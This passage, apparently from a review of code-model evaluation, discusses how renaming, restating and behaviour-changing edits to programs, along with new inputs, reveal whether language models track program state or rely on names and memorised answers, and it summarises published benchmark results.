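For output prediction, the closest study is *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* by Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026). They changed the inputs to short Python functions in some trials and the variable names or syntax in others, but left combining the two kinds of change for later work. Oza and colleagues combined up to five edits in one pair of programs, but chose them at random, so an error on a pair could come from the new names, the new operations or the new behaviour.

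### One program in four versions

Schmalhofer and Glavanov built their altered sentences only from words and phrases in the manual, so participants couldn't spot one by an unfamiliar word. Half of the original sentences stated that an expression was legal, and half stated that one was illegal. Test items made from programs need similar precautions. If every original used `>` and every changed version used `>=`, a model could spot the changed versions by that symbol alone. Half of the originals should therefore use `>=`, with `>` in their changed versions.

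The original in this example adds up the prices above 10:

```
def sum_large(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > 10:
            total = total + price
    return total
```

Given the prices 5, 10, 12 and 20, it returns 32. After each price in turn, `total` is 0, 0, 12 and 32.

The reworded version has new names and is otherwise identical:

```
def add_big(costs):
    amount = 0
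    for cost in costs:
        if cost > 10:
            amount = amount + cost
    return amount
```

It still returns 32. Like the paraphrased sentences about LISP, it makes the same statements in different words.

The restated version uses different operations to the same effect. It skips a price of 10 or less, where the original adds a price above 10:

```
def sum_large(prices):
    total = 0
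    for price in prices:
        if price <= 10:
            continue
        total = total + price
    return total
```

This also returns 32, and `total` takes the same values along the way. It is the counterpart of the meaning-changed sentence, which differed in meaning from the original but was still true of LISP. A tester could also restate the program by starting from the sum of all the prices, 47, and subtracting the small ones. The output would still be 32, but `total` would go from 47 to 42 to 32, so that version would suit questions about output but not about state.

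In the changed version, "above 10" becomes "at least 10":

```
def sum_large(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price >= 10:
            total = total + price
    return total
```

After the edit, the function returns 42 because it now includes the 10 in the sum. The function's name is accurate for both thresholds. If the name were `sum_above_10`, the edit would also make it inaccurate, and the tester would have changed two things at once.

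The last item keeps the original program and replaces the 10 in the input with 11, so the function returns 43. Unlike the changed version, it alters the computed values without altering the program. The benchmark in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) also pairs identical source code with two inputs. The paper warns that a new input can also change which branches a program takes, what arithmetic it does and how long the answer is. Here, the program takes a branch for 11 that it skips for 10. Replacing the 10 with 9 is a useful control because it changes the input just as much but leaves the output at 32.

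### Two ways of asking

One way is to show a model the original program beside another version and ask whether they behave alike. *EquiBench* (2025), a benchmark of program pairs, gives the model both programs and a definition of equivalence and asks for only "Yes" or "No". Such answers can be scored with d-prime, but models often lean heavily towards one of them. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on pairs written in the same language. It was right about practically all of the equivalent pairs but only 2 or 3% of the others. On EquiBench, which has equal numbers of both, it scored 51%, which a model could get either by guessing or by answering "Yes" nearly every time. GPT-o4-mini leaned towards "No" on Python programs, getting 80% of the equivalent pairs right and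 93% of the others. A test therefore needs equal numbers of both kinds of pair and a separate score for each.

A correct "yes" can also rest on a false claim about a program's state. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 about two versions of a program for drawing a fractal. The model correctly judged them equivalent, but it wrongly argued that the variables `x` and `y` have the same values in both versions at the start of each pass of the outer loop. One version resets them just before that point, and the other resets them just after it. In one run, `x` and `y` were 0 and 0 in the first version at the start of the second pass, but 5 and 0 in the other.

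When two versions behave differently, the tester can ask the model for an input that shows the difference, and check the answer by running both versions on it. For the changed version above, any list of prices containing a 10 works. No single input can show that two versions are equivalent, so Wang and colleagues had models write proofs that a computer could check.

The other way of asking is output prediction, which uses one version and one input at a time. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) did this in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* The model has to complete a line of code stating what the function returns for a given input. Their example, a function that adds up even numbers, with renamed and restated versions, is close to the one here. All of their edits preserve behaviour, so they have no counterpart to the changed version.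 The model is unlikely to guess the right output by chance, but a correct answer covers only one input, and there is no yes-rate from which to calculate d-prime.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mächtle, Serr and colleagues, 2026) uses a format that does produce yes-rates. The tester shows a program, an input and a proposed output, and asks whether the output is right. The wrong proposals come from running the same program on a different input. In the example, the tester would show the original program with the first input and propose 43, the right answer for the other input.

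The two questions measure slightly different abilities. Predicting output more directly tests whether a model can follow a particular run, while judging equivalence tests whether it can generalise across runs. Someone can judge the restated version correctly by knowing that "skip if 10 or less" means the same as "add if above 10", without following any values through the loop. Conversely, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B predicted both outputs correctly for more than 90% of their program pairs, yet produced the fewest acceptable proofs of equivalence among five models.

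### What different readers would answer

Three hypothetical readers illustrate what the versions can separate. All three know that the original returns 32 for the first input. The first judges only surface form, by how many tokens (single names, numbers or symbols) match. Ignoring layout, the reworded version differs from the original by ten tokens, the restated version by two and the changed version by one. The second reader knows which operations each program states, whatever the names, but can't work out their result, while the third tracks the program's state.

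| Question | Relies on surface form | Relies on stated operations | Tracks state (correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the reworded version behave like the original? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the restated version? | Probably yes | No | Yes |
| Does the changed version? | Yes | No | No |
| What does the original return? | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| What does the reworded version return? | 32 if the program still looks familiar, otherwise a guess | 32 | 32 |
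| What does the restated version return? | 32 | A guess | 32 |
| What does the changed version return? | 32 | A guess | 42 |
| What does the original return with 11 in place of 10? | 32 | 32 or a guess | 43 |

These are predictions about idealised readers, and a real model may combine all three methods. Each reader has a different pattern across the three judgements, though no single row identifies a method. Only the restated version separates a reader who knows the operations from one who tracks state, and even then the first may know a rule that makes the two conditions equivalent. Restatements further from the original make this less likely but require larger edits.

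### Why wording and state must vary independently

A model that has memorised the answer 32 will get the original, reworded and restated versions right without computing anything. Adding more behaviour-preserving versions doesn't help much, because 32 is the right answer to all of them. The changed version and the new input expose a remembered answer.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) reports many errors of this kind. The researchers made small changes to the behaviour of programs and asked eight models to write tests for the new versions. Of 119,163 tests, 23,977 failed, and more than 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program. One program counted the distinct strings in its input. After the researchers changed it to ignore the last string, GPT-5.2 wrote a test that supplied ten strings and expected the answer 10,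 though the new program returned 9.

Haroon and colleagues attribute such answers to patterns from training. But a model could also overlook a small edit, or assume it is a mistake and describe what the program was meant to do. An answer of 32 to the changed version therefore shows that the model didn't account for the edit, but not why. Telling the model that a program may do something unusual, and that the question is what it actually returns, removes the last of these explanations.

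Rewording disrupts some memorised answers. For *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of security flaws in Rust programs, researchers deliberately trained three models on the test items. Edits classed as benign in the benchmark then removed up to 71.2 points of the resulting gain in locating the faulty lines. But two of the models remained highly accurate at judging whether a program had a flaw. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) similarly cautions that renaming may not disturb some memorised programs enough to lower a model's score. Correct answers to the first three versions therefore provide some, but weak, evidence that a model tracks state.

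Adding only the changed version could also let a model judge equivalence by the size of the edit. In the example, the edits that preserve behaviour are larger than the edit that changes it, so a model could get every pair right by treating a one-token difference as a change in behaviour and larger differences as harmless. Haroon and colleagues had the same imbalance, with behaviour-preserving edits that usually covered one or two lines and behaviour-changing edits that covered only one.

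The solution is to write every wording with both conditions and run each program on both inputs. The restated version of "at least 10", for instance, skips a price if it is below 10. The correct outputs don't depend on the wording:

| Condition | Input 5, 10, 12, 20 | Input 5, 11, 12, 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10 | 32 | 43 |
| At least 10 | 42 | 43 |

With three wordings, this makes twelve items from one program, and a model that always answers 32 gets only three right. The second input also catches a model that gives a higher answer whenever it sees `>=`, because the program returns 43 with either condition. Always answering 43 is still right for half the items, which more inputs would prevent. Spiess and colleagues give credit for a program only if the model is right on every input, a strict score that suits such a set.

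### What does not carry over from people

The human test measured memory, but a code model usually still has the program in its input when it answers. Asking whether a line appeared word for word would only require the model to compare two strings, so a capable model could score near the maximum whether or not it understood the program. Placing unrelated text between the program and the question, as in the LISP study, was meant to clear memory of the wording, but it doesn't have the same effect on a model that can still read the program. Deleting the program would leave the model with only the notes it had written. Since the test can't measure forgetting, it has to show which information an answer depends on.

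This changes what the score for wording means. Students who rejected a paraphrase showed that they remembered the exact text. If a model gives different outputs for the original and reworded versions of a program, its answer depends on names that don't affect the program's result.

Each student in the human test saw only one form of a sentence, because a student who saw two could have compared them. For output prediction, a tester can give a model every version of a program in separate sessions, with nothing carried over between them, and compare its answers program by program. The conditions must be the same for every version. The model must not run the code, and the tester has to decide whether it may write out its reasoning first. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, reasoning raised accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points.

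### Checking the items

The tester should run every version, even when it comes from a published tool. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) checked 39 published edits meant to preserve a program's behaviour and found that 23 changed it. The tester should also run each version more than once, because its output may vary. Repeated runs for the benchmark with two inputs per program exposed two such programs, which were dropped. A later audit still found seven cases with errors in the points at which the benchmark asked about a program's state, and 69 answers had to be collected again.

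Checking whether two programs are equivalent takes more than one input. The original and changed versions in the example differ only when the list contains a 10. If a tester draws four prices at random from 1 to 1,000, the list has about a 0.4% chance of including a 10, and 100 such lists would all miss the difference about two-thirds of the time. The inputs should therefore include values on and beside every threshold, here 9, 10 and 11, and unusual cases such as an empty list. Oza and colleagues kept a preserving edit only if the program still passed all its tests, and a breaking edit only if it failed at least one. They point out that passing a finite set of tests does not prove that two programs are equivalent.

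The tester must also state which inputs are allowed, because the original and restated versions give different results for some inputs. Python has a special value, NaN, for an undefined number, and both `>` and `<=` give false when they compare NaN with 10. The original therefore leaves NaN out of the total, but the restated version adds it and returns NaN. The two versions are equivalent if every price is a whole number, and the tester should include that condition in the question.

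Edit size is easiest to control with matched pairs. Replacing `price > 10` with `price >= 11` changes two tokens and preserves the behaviour for whole numbers, while replacing it with `price >= 9` changes the same two tokens but raises the output to 42. The usual measure of edit size is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one program into the other. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) prefers this to CodeBLEU, a common measure of similarity between programs. In two of its examples, CodeBLEU scored a rewrite of whole statements as a smaller change than a short repair that also renamed a few variables.

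An edit's position matters as well as its size. In *Consistent or Sensitive?*, Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026) found that models revising code failed more often when a harmless edit was close to the lines they had to revise. Both edits in a matched pair should therefore be in the same place.

An edit can also make code look strange. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) checked for this with cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, and found that its edits had not made the code less natural. Names need particular care. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska renamed variables to random strings such as `uoWIfiQc`, which removes the meaning of a name but also adds an odd sequence of letters. Spiess and colleagues instead drew names from 50 popular Python projects, choosing common ones more often, so that the new names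 would be familiar but out of place.

An edit can also make a program easier for a model. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), storing a complicated condition in a variable allowed a model to repair a program it had previously failed to fix. A tester who assumes the original is the easiest version could mistake such an improvement for noise.

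Finally, the programs have to be hard enough to produce some errors but not so hard that every answer is wrong. The six-line example is probably too easy for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% on the short functions that Spiess and colleagues used, with both the original and the new inputs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* includes 120 much harder questions about a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The best of the seven model settings tested answered six correctly, and the others answered none.

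### Neutral and misleading names

The reworded version above uses near-synonyms, so its names still suggest the right purpose. Other kinds of renaming remove that information or make it false. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) separate several kinds in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. Applied to the example, they might look like this:

| Kind of name | Function | Input list | Running total | Each item |
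| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | `sum_large` | `prices` | `total` | `price` |
| Near-synonym | `add_big` | `costs` | `amount` | `cost` |
| Neutral | `func0` | `var0` | `var1` | `var2` |
| Misleading | `find_lowest` | `scores` | `lowest` | `score` |
| Shuffled | `sum_large` | `total` | `price` | `prices` |

All five versions return 32 for the first input. Shuffling the names attaches the same words to the wrong things, so it produces confusion without adding new words. *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024) already tested random and shuffled names separately.

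Misleading names make it possible to predict a particular mistake. A model that relies on the name `find_lowest` should answer 5, the lowest number in the list, whereas an answer of 31 looks more like an arithmetic error. Shen and colleagues take their misleading names from another program and check whether a model's answers move towards what that program does. Neutral names don't allow such a prediction, so a wrong answer could mean that the model needed the information in the original names or that names like `var1` make code harder to follow.

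Renaming must change only the names in a program. Shen and colleagues rename only what the supplied code itself defines, and exclude cases where a name can affect how the program runs. They then compare the two programs' syntax trees, which represent their grammatical structure, to confirm that only the names differ. Comments and descriptions also need checking, since a comment that mentions prices would still reveal what the program is about after its names have been made neutral.

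A lower score after neutral renaming is not always a fault. Names are legitimate evidence of what a program is for, and Shen and colleagues point out that descriptive names help people find errors faster. A model that can't state the program's purpose after renaming has lost information it needed. But the code and the input completely determine the output, so a model that predicts 32 with the original names and fails with neutral ones was relying on information the task didn't require. Relying on names may still be sensible, since they are usually accurate in ordinary code, but it produces wrong answers when the names and the code disagree.

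## Changing the wording while behaviour stays the same

If a model's answers get worse after an edit that preserves a program's behaviour, how to interpret the decline depends on what the edit changed. Renaming alters only the surface form. Swapping the branches of an `if` statement, or passing a value through an extra variable, also alters the operations written in the program, so even a model that ignored names could fail.

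Most published results come from describing, debugging or revising code, where names can legitimately help. Fewer come from predicting a program's output. The results also come from older models. The newest model in the three most detailed studies is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for models released in late 2026.

### Four sets of names for the same program

Shen and colleagues ran the most complete study of renaming. They gave models the same programs with original, near-synonym, neutral and misleading names. They prompted four general models, all released by 2024, and trained several smaller ones for particular tasks.

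In their matching task, a model sees a function and a short description and says whether the two belong together. Accuracy on 600 functions fell steadily as the names got worse:

| Model | Original | Near-synonym | Neutral | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3% | 71.5% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
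| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |

Most of the loss came from the models rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of correct descriptions with the original names but only 39% with misleading names, though it still rejected 97% of wrong descriptions with the misleading names. It may have lost the ability to tell correct descriptions from wrong ones, or it may only have become less willing to accept descriptions. D-prime cannot be used to distinguish these explanations because the models rejected every wrong description with the original names, so it has no finite value for that condition.

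Making the model choose between two descriptions avoids the problem, as making readers choose between two endings did for Fletcher and Chrysler. Shen and colleagues had each model choose between the correct description and the description of the program the misleading names came from.

| Model | Original | Neutral | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
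| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Neutral names barely changed the scores of three of the models. These models could pick the right description without informative variable and function names, so much of their loss in the matching task probably came from a tendency to answer no. But misleading names lowered their scores by 20 to 25 points. If new names had only made the code harder to read, neutral names should have lowered scores by a similar amount, so the misleading names must have drawn some answers towards the other program.

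This is much better evidence of reliance on names than the fall in accuracy alone. But the models also used other information, since judging only by the misleading names would have made them wrong nearly every time, and these three were right about three-quarters of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo's 52% looks like guessing, though a model that followed the code half the time and the names the other half would score about the same.

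Some of the right answers may still have come from names, because Shen and colleagues had not changed the names of external functions and variables. In another version of the matching task, they moved these names away from the lines that used them, and accuracy fell by another two to four points. The drop probably understates how much the names mattered, because each one still appeared once in the program.

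### When names are part of the answer

The size of the loss on the other tasks depended on how much the words in a program help with each task. In code search, a system ranks programs by their similarity to a written query. The score is the average of one divided by the correct program's rank, so a system that always ranks it first scores 1. With misleading names, the score of CodeBERT, a small model for code, fell from 0.93 to 0.37. GraphCodeBERT, which has the same design but also receives information about data flow, fell from 0.94 to 0.46. GraphCodeBERT also lost less with neutral names, scoring 0.80 to CodeBERT's 0.73.

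Shen and colleagues scored models' one-sentence summaries by the words they shared, in the same order, with a human description. GPT-4o-mini scored 17.8 out of 100 with the original names, 14.4 with neutral names and 13.7 with misleading ones. Summaries of programs with misleading names were most similar to the correct description, but they were more similar to the description of the other program than to a random one. So here too the errors tended towards the other program, though the names only partly determined what the models wrote.

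The score is a poor measure of understanding, however. When the researchers scrambled every token of the programs, destroying the order of the operations, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries still scored 15.0, the same as for intact programs with neutral names. A few recognisable words are evidently enough for much of the score, so a lower score is little evidence about whether a model can follow a program.

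In the completion test, the researchers showed each model a function's first line and part of its body. This test is harder because they then ran the finished function and checked its results. Misleading names, which contradict the information in the original names, lowered the pass rate by 11 to 29 points. Neutral names, which only remove that information, had little effect. They lowered the pass rate by 2 to 4 points for three models and raised it by 3 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. All four models did better with neutral names than with near-synonyms.

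One completion shows what following a name can look like. The original function computes how far a list's numbers lie from their mean, on average. After renaming, it began like this:

```
def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line still computes the mean. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean is 2.5 and the function should return 1. GPT-3.5-turbo completed the function correctly with the original names and with neutral ones. With the names shown here, its completion discarded the mean and returned the difference between the counts of even and odd numbers, which is 0 for this list. That is the program one would expect from the names, and an arithmetic slip is unlikely to produce it.

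Shen and colleagues present this as a single case and don't estimate how common such errors are. The model's choice was also more reasonable than it looks, because the opening of a function doesn't fully determine the rest, and a programmer asked to finish it would normally assume the name describes its purpose. Completion therefore tests a reader's idea of a program's purpose as well as its behaviour.

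The code itself determined the answer in only one of their experiments. They asked models to choose a variable's type, such as string or dictionary, from 15 options in 317 cases where the nearby code made the type clear. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder, or with a name that suggested another type, changed accuracy by between −3 and +2 points. None of these changes was statistically reliable.

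That result suggests that models rely less on names when the code is sufficient, but the comparison is uneven. The type test changed one name in each program, while the main tests changed every name the program defined. Many of the types were also easy. Output prediction would be a better comparison because names never affect the right answer, and Spiess and colleagues included renaming in their study of output prediction.

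### Whether models can learn to discount names

Shen and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the effect on the summary task. They showed models examples with altered names, or told them that the names might be wrong and asked them to substitute neutral ones before answering. Both methods recovered some of the loss in several cases, but neither recovered all of it.

Training helped the smaller models more. Training CodeBERT on programs with neutral names raised its summary score on misleading names from 9.8 to 13.8, but lowered its score on original names from 19.5 to 18.5. Training it on a mixture of programs with original and neutral names kept its score on original names nearly unchanged, but raised its score on misleading names only to 10.4.

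The researchers concluded that the reliance on names is entrenched. Their choice of task weakens that conclusion, because a human description often uses the same words as the original names. A model given a program with neutral names has to find those words some other way, and would probably score lower even if it understood the program perfectly. Repeating the experiment with the task of choosing between two descriptions would be more informative, since three of the models could already do that task with neutral names.

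### Finding the same fault twice

The loss was much larger in debugging. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, began with 1,307 Java and Python programs and introduced simple faults, such as a loop that stops one step early. They gave each faulty program to ten models, with a statement of what it should do, and asked for the number of the faulty line. Whenever a model answered correctly, they edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked that model again. The models missed the fault in 78% of these second attempts.

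This figure may overstate the share of faults that the models had found by matching text, because some of the misses could be due to chance. The models were unreliable before any edit. GPT-4o, for instance, found between 20% and 33% of the Python faults, depending on the type. Suppose a model finds 30% of all faults, and the researchers then repeat the question without an edit. If the model always finds the same faults, it will find them all again. If it instead has a 30% chance of finding each fault on every attempt, it will miss about 70% of those it found the first time.

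Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. A second attempt on the unchanged programs would show where, but Haroon and colleagues don't report one. The edits may therefore have caused much less than a 78% loss.

Comparisons between edits are more reliable, because the faults were selected in the same way before each edit. Models found 29% of the faults again after misleading variable names were added, 26% after misleading comments and 20% after code that never runs. Repeating an edit within a program lowered success further. Success fell from 43% with one edit to 29% with eight in Python, and from 16% to 9% in Java. Chance variation in the first answers can't explain that decline.

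Changing names or comments doesn't change the program's operations, although a misleading comment describes them falsely. Unreachable code adds operations to the text that never run. The figures could therefore mean that changing the operations written in the code disrupts models more than changing names does.

They could also come from trouble counting lines. Renaming a variable leaves every line where it was, while inserting code moves the lines below it. A model that had to count lines for itself could recognise the fault and still give the wrong line number. Trouble counting would also help explain why 56% of the faults that models located were in the first quarter of a program and only 6% in the last, though models may also handle the later parts of long programs less well.

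The wrong answers would help decide between these explanations. In one program that simulates a car, the fault was in the code for the car's vertical movement. Haroon and colleagues inserted an unreachable function for checking sensor readings, and the model identified a line inside that function as the fault. Miscounting is unlikely to explain this answer. The model seems to have treated code that could not run as the cause of the program's behaviour.

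Another example, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, is less clear. The program places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and the model found the bug, a loop that ended one row too early. The researchers then renamed the board `final_result`, gave the main function a misleading name, and added a comment saying that a function counted queens. This time the model picked a line that adds to the list of results. The board's new name may have led it to that line, but one answer isn't enough to tell. Counting how often wrong answers pointed to inserted or misleadingly named code would give stronger evidence of reliance on wording than the 78% does.

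### Nine edits to Java methods

Pirouzkhah and colleagues tested models that revise code in response to a reviewer's comment, such as a request to check for a missing user profile before saving it. They applied nine kinds of edit one at a time, which allows a clearer comparison between changing names and changing operations. But they tested a model on edited versions of a method if at least one of its ten attempts at the original had succeeded, so some of the failures after an edit may be due to chance, as in the debugging study.

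The answer key for each edited method was the developer's own revision, edited in the same way. Five models had matched the developer exactly on the same 464 original methods, and the table averages their published losses on edited versions of those methods. "Exact match" requires the same text as the answer key, while "requested changes" allows a model to change other things too.

| Edit | Level it changes | Loss in exact match (points) | Loss in requested changes (points) |
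| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random variable names | Surface form | 12 | 8 |
| Existing names shuffled | Surface form | 16 | 10 |
| Wrapper that catches errors and passes them on | Stated operations | 13 | 7 |
| Error that never occurs | Stated operations | 15 | 8 |
| Assignment that never runs | Stated operations | 17 | 7 |
| Two independent lines swapped | Order of operations | 20 | 11 |
| Result stored in a variable before its return | Stated operations | 23 | 7 |
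| Variables copied, and the copies used instead | Stated operations | 30 | 15 |
| `if` and `else` branches swapped | Stated operations | 34 | 19 |

Renaming lowered exact match less than most of the rewrites did. Swapping the branches lowered it more than twice as much as shuffling the names. A model that fails after such a swap may depend on the surface form, but it may also have trouble working out that the new condition and the new order of branches cancel out. The loss from swapping is therefore weaker evidence that a model relies on wording than the smaller loss from renaming.

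The two scores differ most when the edit stores a result in a variable. This edit lowered exact match by 23 points but the score for requested changes by only 7, so the models usually did what the reviewer wanted but also changed something else. They may have removed the unnecessary variable, as a careful programmer might. Pirouzkhah and colleagues treat a return to the original form as a sign of memorised patterns, but the models could equally have been tidying the code, and the output alone is not enough to tell which.

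Each published loss for swapped lines is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests that the edit applied to only about nine of the shared methods. The copied variables received random names, so copying variables changes both the surface form and the operations. The researchers didn't match the edits for size, and they found that larger edits did more harm. But size, position and program length together explained only about 6% of the variation in whether a model succeeded.

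The researchers suspected that the edits distracted models from the code under review, and tried to direct attention back to it. Repeating the relevant lines in the reviewer's comment made little difference to most models. Moving the comment into the code lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's exact matches by an average of 29 points and those of a small model called T5 by 41. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by an average of 3 points but lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 11. If distraction was the cause, these changes were not effective remedies.

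### Judging two wordings side by side

A model that judges equivalence is given both versions at once, so it can compare their wording directly. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2025) tested models on this task in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* Their benchmark, SeqCoBench, edits Python programs in more than 20 ways, some that preserve behaviour and some that change it. The models did hardly better than traditional scores of textual similarity.

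Those scores involve no representation of what a program does, so a model's similar accuracy is little evidence that it has one. The models may still have been doing something other than comparing text, since two methods can reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes. Only comparing the two methods' answers pair by pair would show whether they agree.

*EquiBench* groups its program pairs by how they differ, which makes it easier to separate the textbase from the situation model. An early version tested 17 models, and guessing would give 50% accuracy in every category.

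| How the equivalent pairs differ | Language | Mean accuracy | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | Python | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Algorithm | Python | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Algorithm and names | Python | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Heavily optimised instructions | Assembly | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Reorganised loops and memory use | CUDA, for graphics processors | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| Removal of code with no effect | C | 47.9% | 68.8% |

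As in the revision study, renaming was the easiest change for the models. Changing the names as well as the algorithm seems to have lowered their scores very little compared with changing the algorithm alone. However, the programs with both changes were also shorter, averaging 35 lines rather than 82, which may have hidden a larger drop. The published version of *EquiBench*, which tested 19 models, reports best scores of 63.8% and 76.2% in the two hardest categories.

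The direction of the errors is more informative than the accuracy. o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, accepted 27.5% of the equivalent CUDA pairs and 9.5% of the non-equivalent ones. On assembly, it accepted 69.5% of the equivalent pairs and 0.5% of the non-equivalent ones. In both cases it leaned towards "different", as a reader who rejects unfamiliar paraphrases would. In *QuantumSemEval* (2026), Mondal found the same tendency with 13 models and 260 pairs of quantum programs. The models could reliably spot programs that behaved differently, but had much more trouble recognising equivalent ones.

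D-prime shows that o3-mini's errors on assembly and CUDA have different causes. For assembly, d-prime is about 3.1, so the model separated equivalent from inequivalent pairs well, but its cutoff for calling a pair equivalent was very strict. With a neutral cutoff, the same d-prime would give 94% accuracy instead of 84.5%. For CUDA, d-prime is about 0.7, and a neutral cutoff would raise accuracy only from 59% to 64%. Even that may overstate how well the model judges equivalence, because the inequivalent CUDA pairs came from different programs, and a model might reject some of them just because the code looks different.

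Models can also wrongly judge programs equivalent when they look alike. After o3-mini had correctly judged two CUDA programs equivalent, the *EquiBench* researchers edited one of them, removing a line that makes parallel processes wait for each other. The model still called the programs equivalent. It corrected itself when they hinted at the missing line, so it had the relevant knowledge but had not applied it. A reader who relies on surface form would make both errors, accepting small differences and rejecting large ones.

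The C pairs show that errors can be systematic without an obvious cause. Ten of the 17 models scored below 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.5% on 400 pairs, which is too low for random guessing. Something in the pairs must have led it to the wrong answer. It may have judged by the amount of missing code, which would make it wrong more often than right if the harmless deletions tended to be larger than the harmful ones.

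The C pairs also use a stricter definition of equivalence, which requires the two programs to have the same state at every corresponding point. Two programs can both return 0 when one sets a variable that the other doesn't. A model that considered only the output would call them equivalent and be marked wrong, even though it had traced both programs to their results correctly.

Training can reduce some of these errors. Oza and colleagues improved models' judgements by fine-tuning them on edited pairs. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a model trained to judge Haskell programs made large gains on Python pairs with different names or algorithms, but little or no gain on the C, assembly and CUDA pairs. Because the training used Haskell, familiarity with Python text cannot easily explain the Python gains. But the training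 may have made the model more likely to accept unfamiliar wording without making it better at following programs.

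## Changing the program's state while the wording stays nearly the same

Rewording a program doesn't change its answer, so a model can pass a rewording test by remembering the answer. A state-changing edit makes the remembered answer wrong through a small change to the program or its input that alters the values computed. In the function that adds up prices above 10, the edit could change the operator `>` or one of the prices.

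Changing an operator changes the textbase as well as the program's state, so a reader might notice the new textbase and still not know the result. Changing the input leaves the code intact and changes only the states the program goes through when it runs, which makes it a cleaner test of a situation model. It is also easier, because a tester can generate inputs automatically and run the program to get the answers. The most detailed published results come from tests of this kind.

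### From 29% to 99% on output prediction

Early language models did poorly at this task. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, researchers at Google asked a model with 137 billion parameters what short Python programs would return. Depending on the test, the model saw the program, a description of its purpose, two examples of its inputs and outputs, or some combination of these. Its accuracy never passed 29%.

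The program was the least useful of the three. The model was right 16% of the time with only the program, 18% with only the description, and 27% with only the two examples. Adding the program to the examples raised accuracy to just 29%. Unlike the examples, the program determines the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model was in some sense not really reading the code. It seems to have guessed from the pattern of earlier answers.

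The standard test of output prediction, *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), came three years later. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output. The language model Code Llama 34B wrote about 102,000 functions around common operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. Gu and colleagues removed any that needed heavy arithmetic, raised an error or gave varying results, then drew the 800 at random from the rest. A good programmer should be able to work through each one in about a minute without notes. Every function in the paper's examples is called `f`, so the name gives no clue to what the function does, although the variables often have informative names.

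One of the functions removes any a's from the end of a string, then removes any e's from the end of what is left. For the input "xxxxaaee", the first step removes nothing, because the string ends in "e". The second removes the two e's, so the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx". That would be correct for "xxxxeeaa", which has the same letters in a different order. A reader who knows that the function strips a's and e's but doesn't track the string after each step would give the same answer for both inputs.

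GPT-4 got 63% of the outputs right when it answered immediately and 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. By the end of 2025 the best models scored 99%, which leaves almost no room to compare them on the original items. Models that can run the code also don't need to predict what it does. In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), GLM 5.2, working as a coding agent, solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, which include finding an input for a given output.

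### Ten new inputs for every program

Spiess and colleagues used CRUXEval to test how much of that 99% would remain after small changes to the inputs. They altered each original input according to its type, ran the program on the result and recorded the output. They repeated this until each program had ten new inputs, and dropped programs that accept too few different inputs, which left 684 programs. They tested 14 models: eleven open ones with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

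The procedure rejected repeated inputs but not repeated outputs, so a new input can have the same answer as the original. A model that only memorised the original answer would still get some of the new items right. The drop in accuracy on new inputs may therefore understate how much a model relies on memory.

The table gives ordinary accuracy and the researchers' strict score for six of the models. The strict score is the share of programs on which a model is right for all ten new inputs. The last column shows what the strict score would be if a model's errors were spread at random over all the items, calculated by raising its accuracy on new inputs to the tenth power.

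| Model | Original input | New inputs | All ten right | All ten right if errors were random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4% | 33.8% | 11.8% | under 0.1% |
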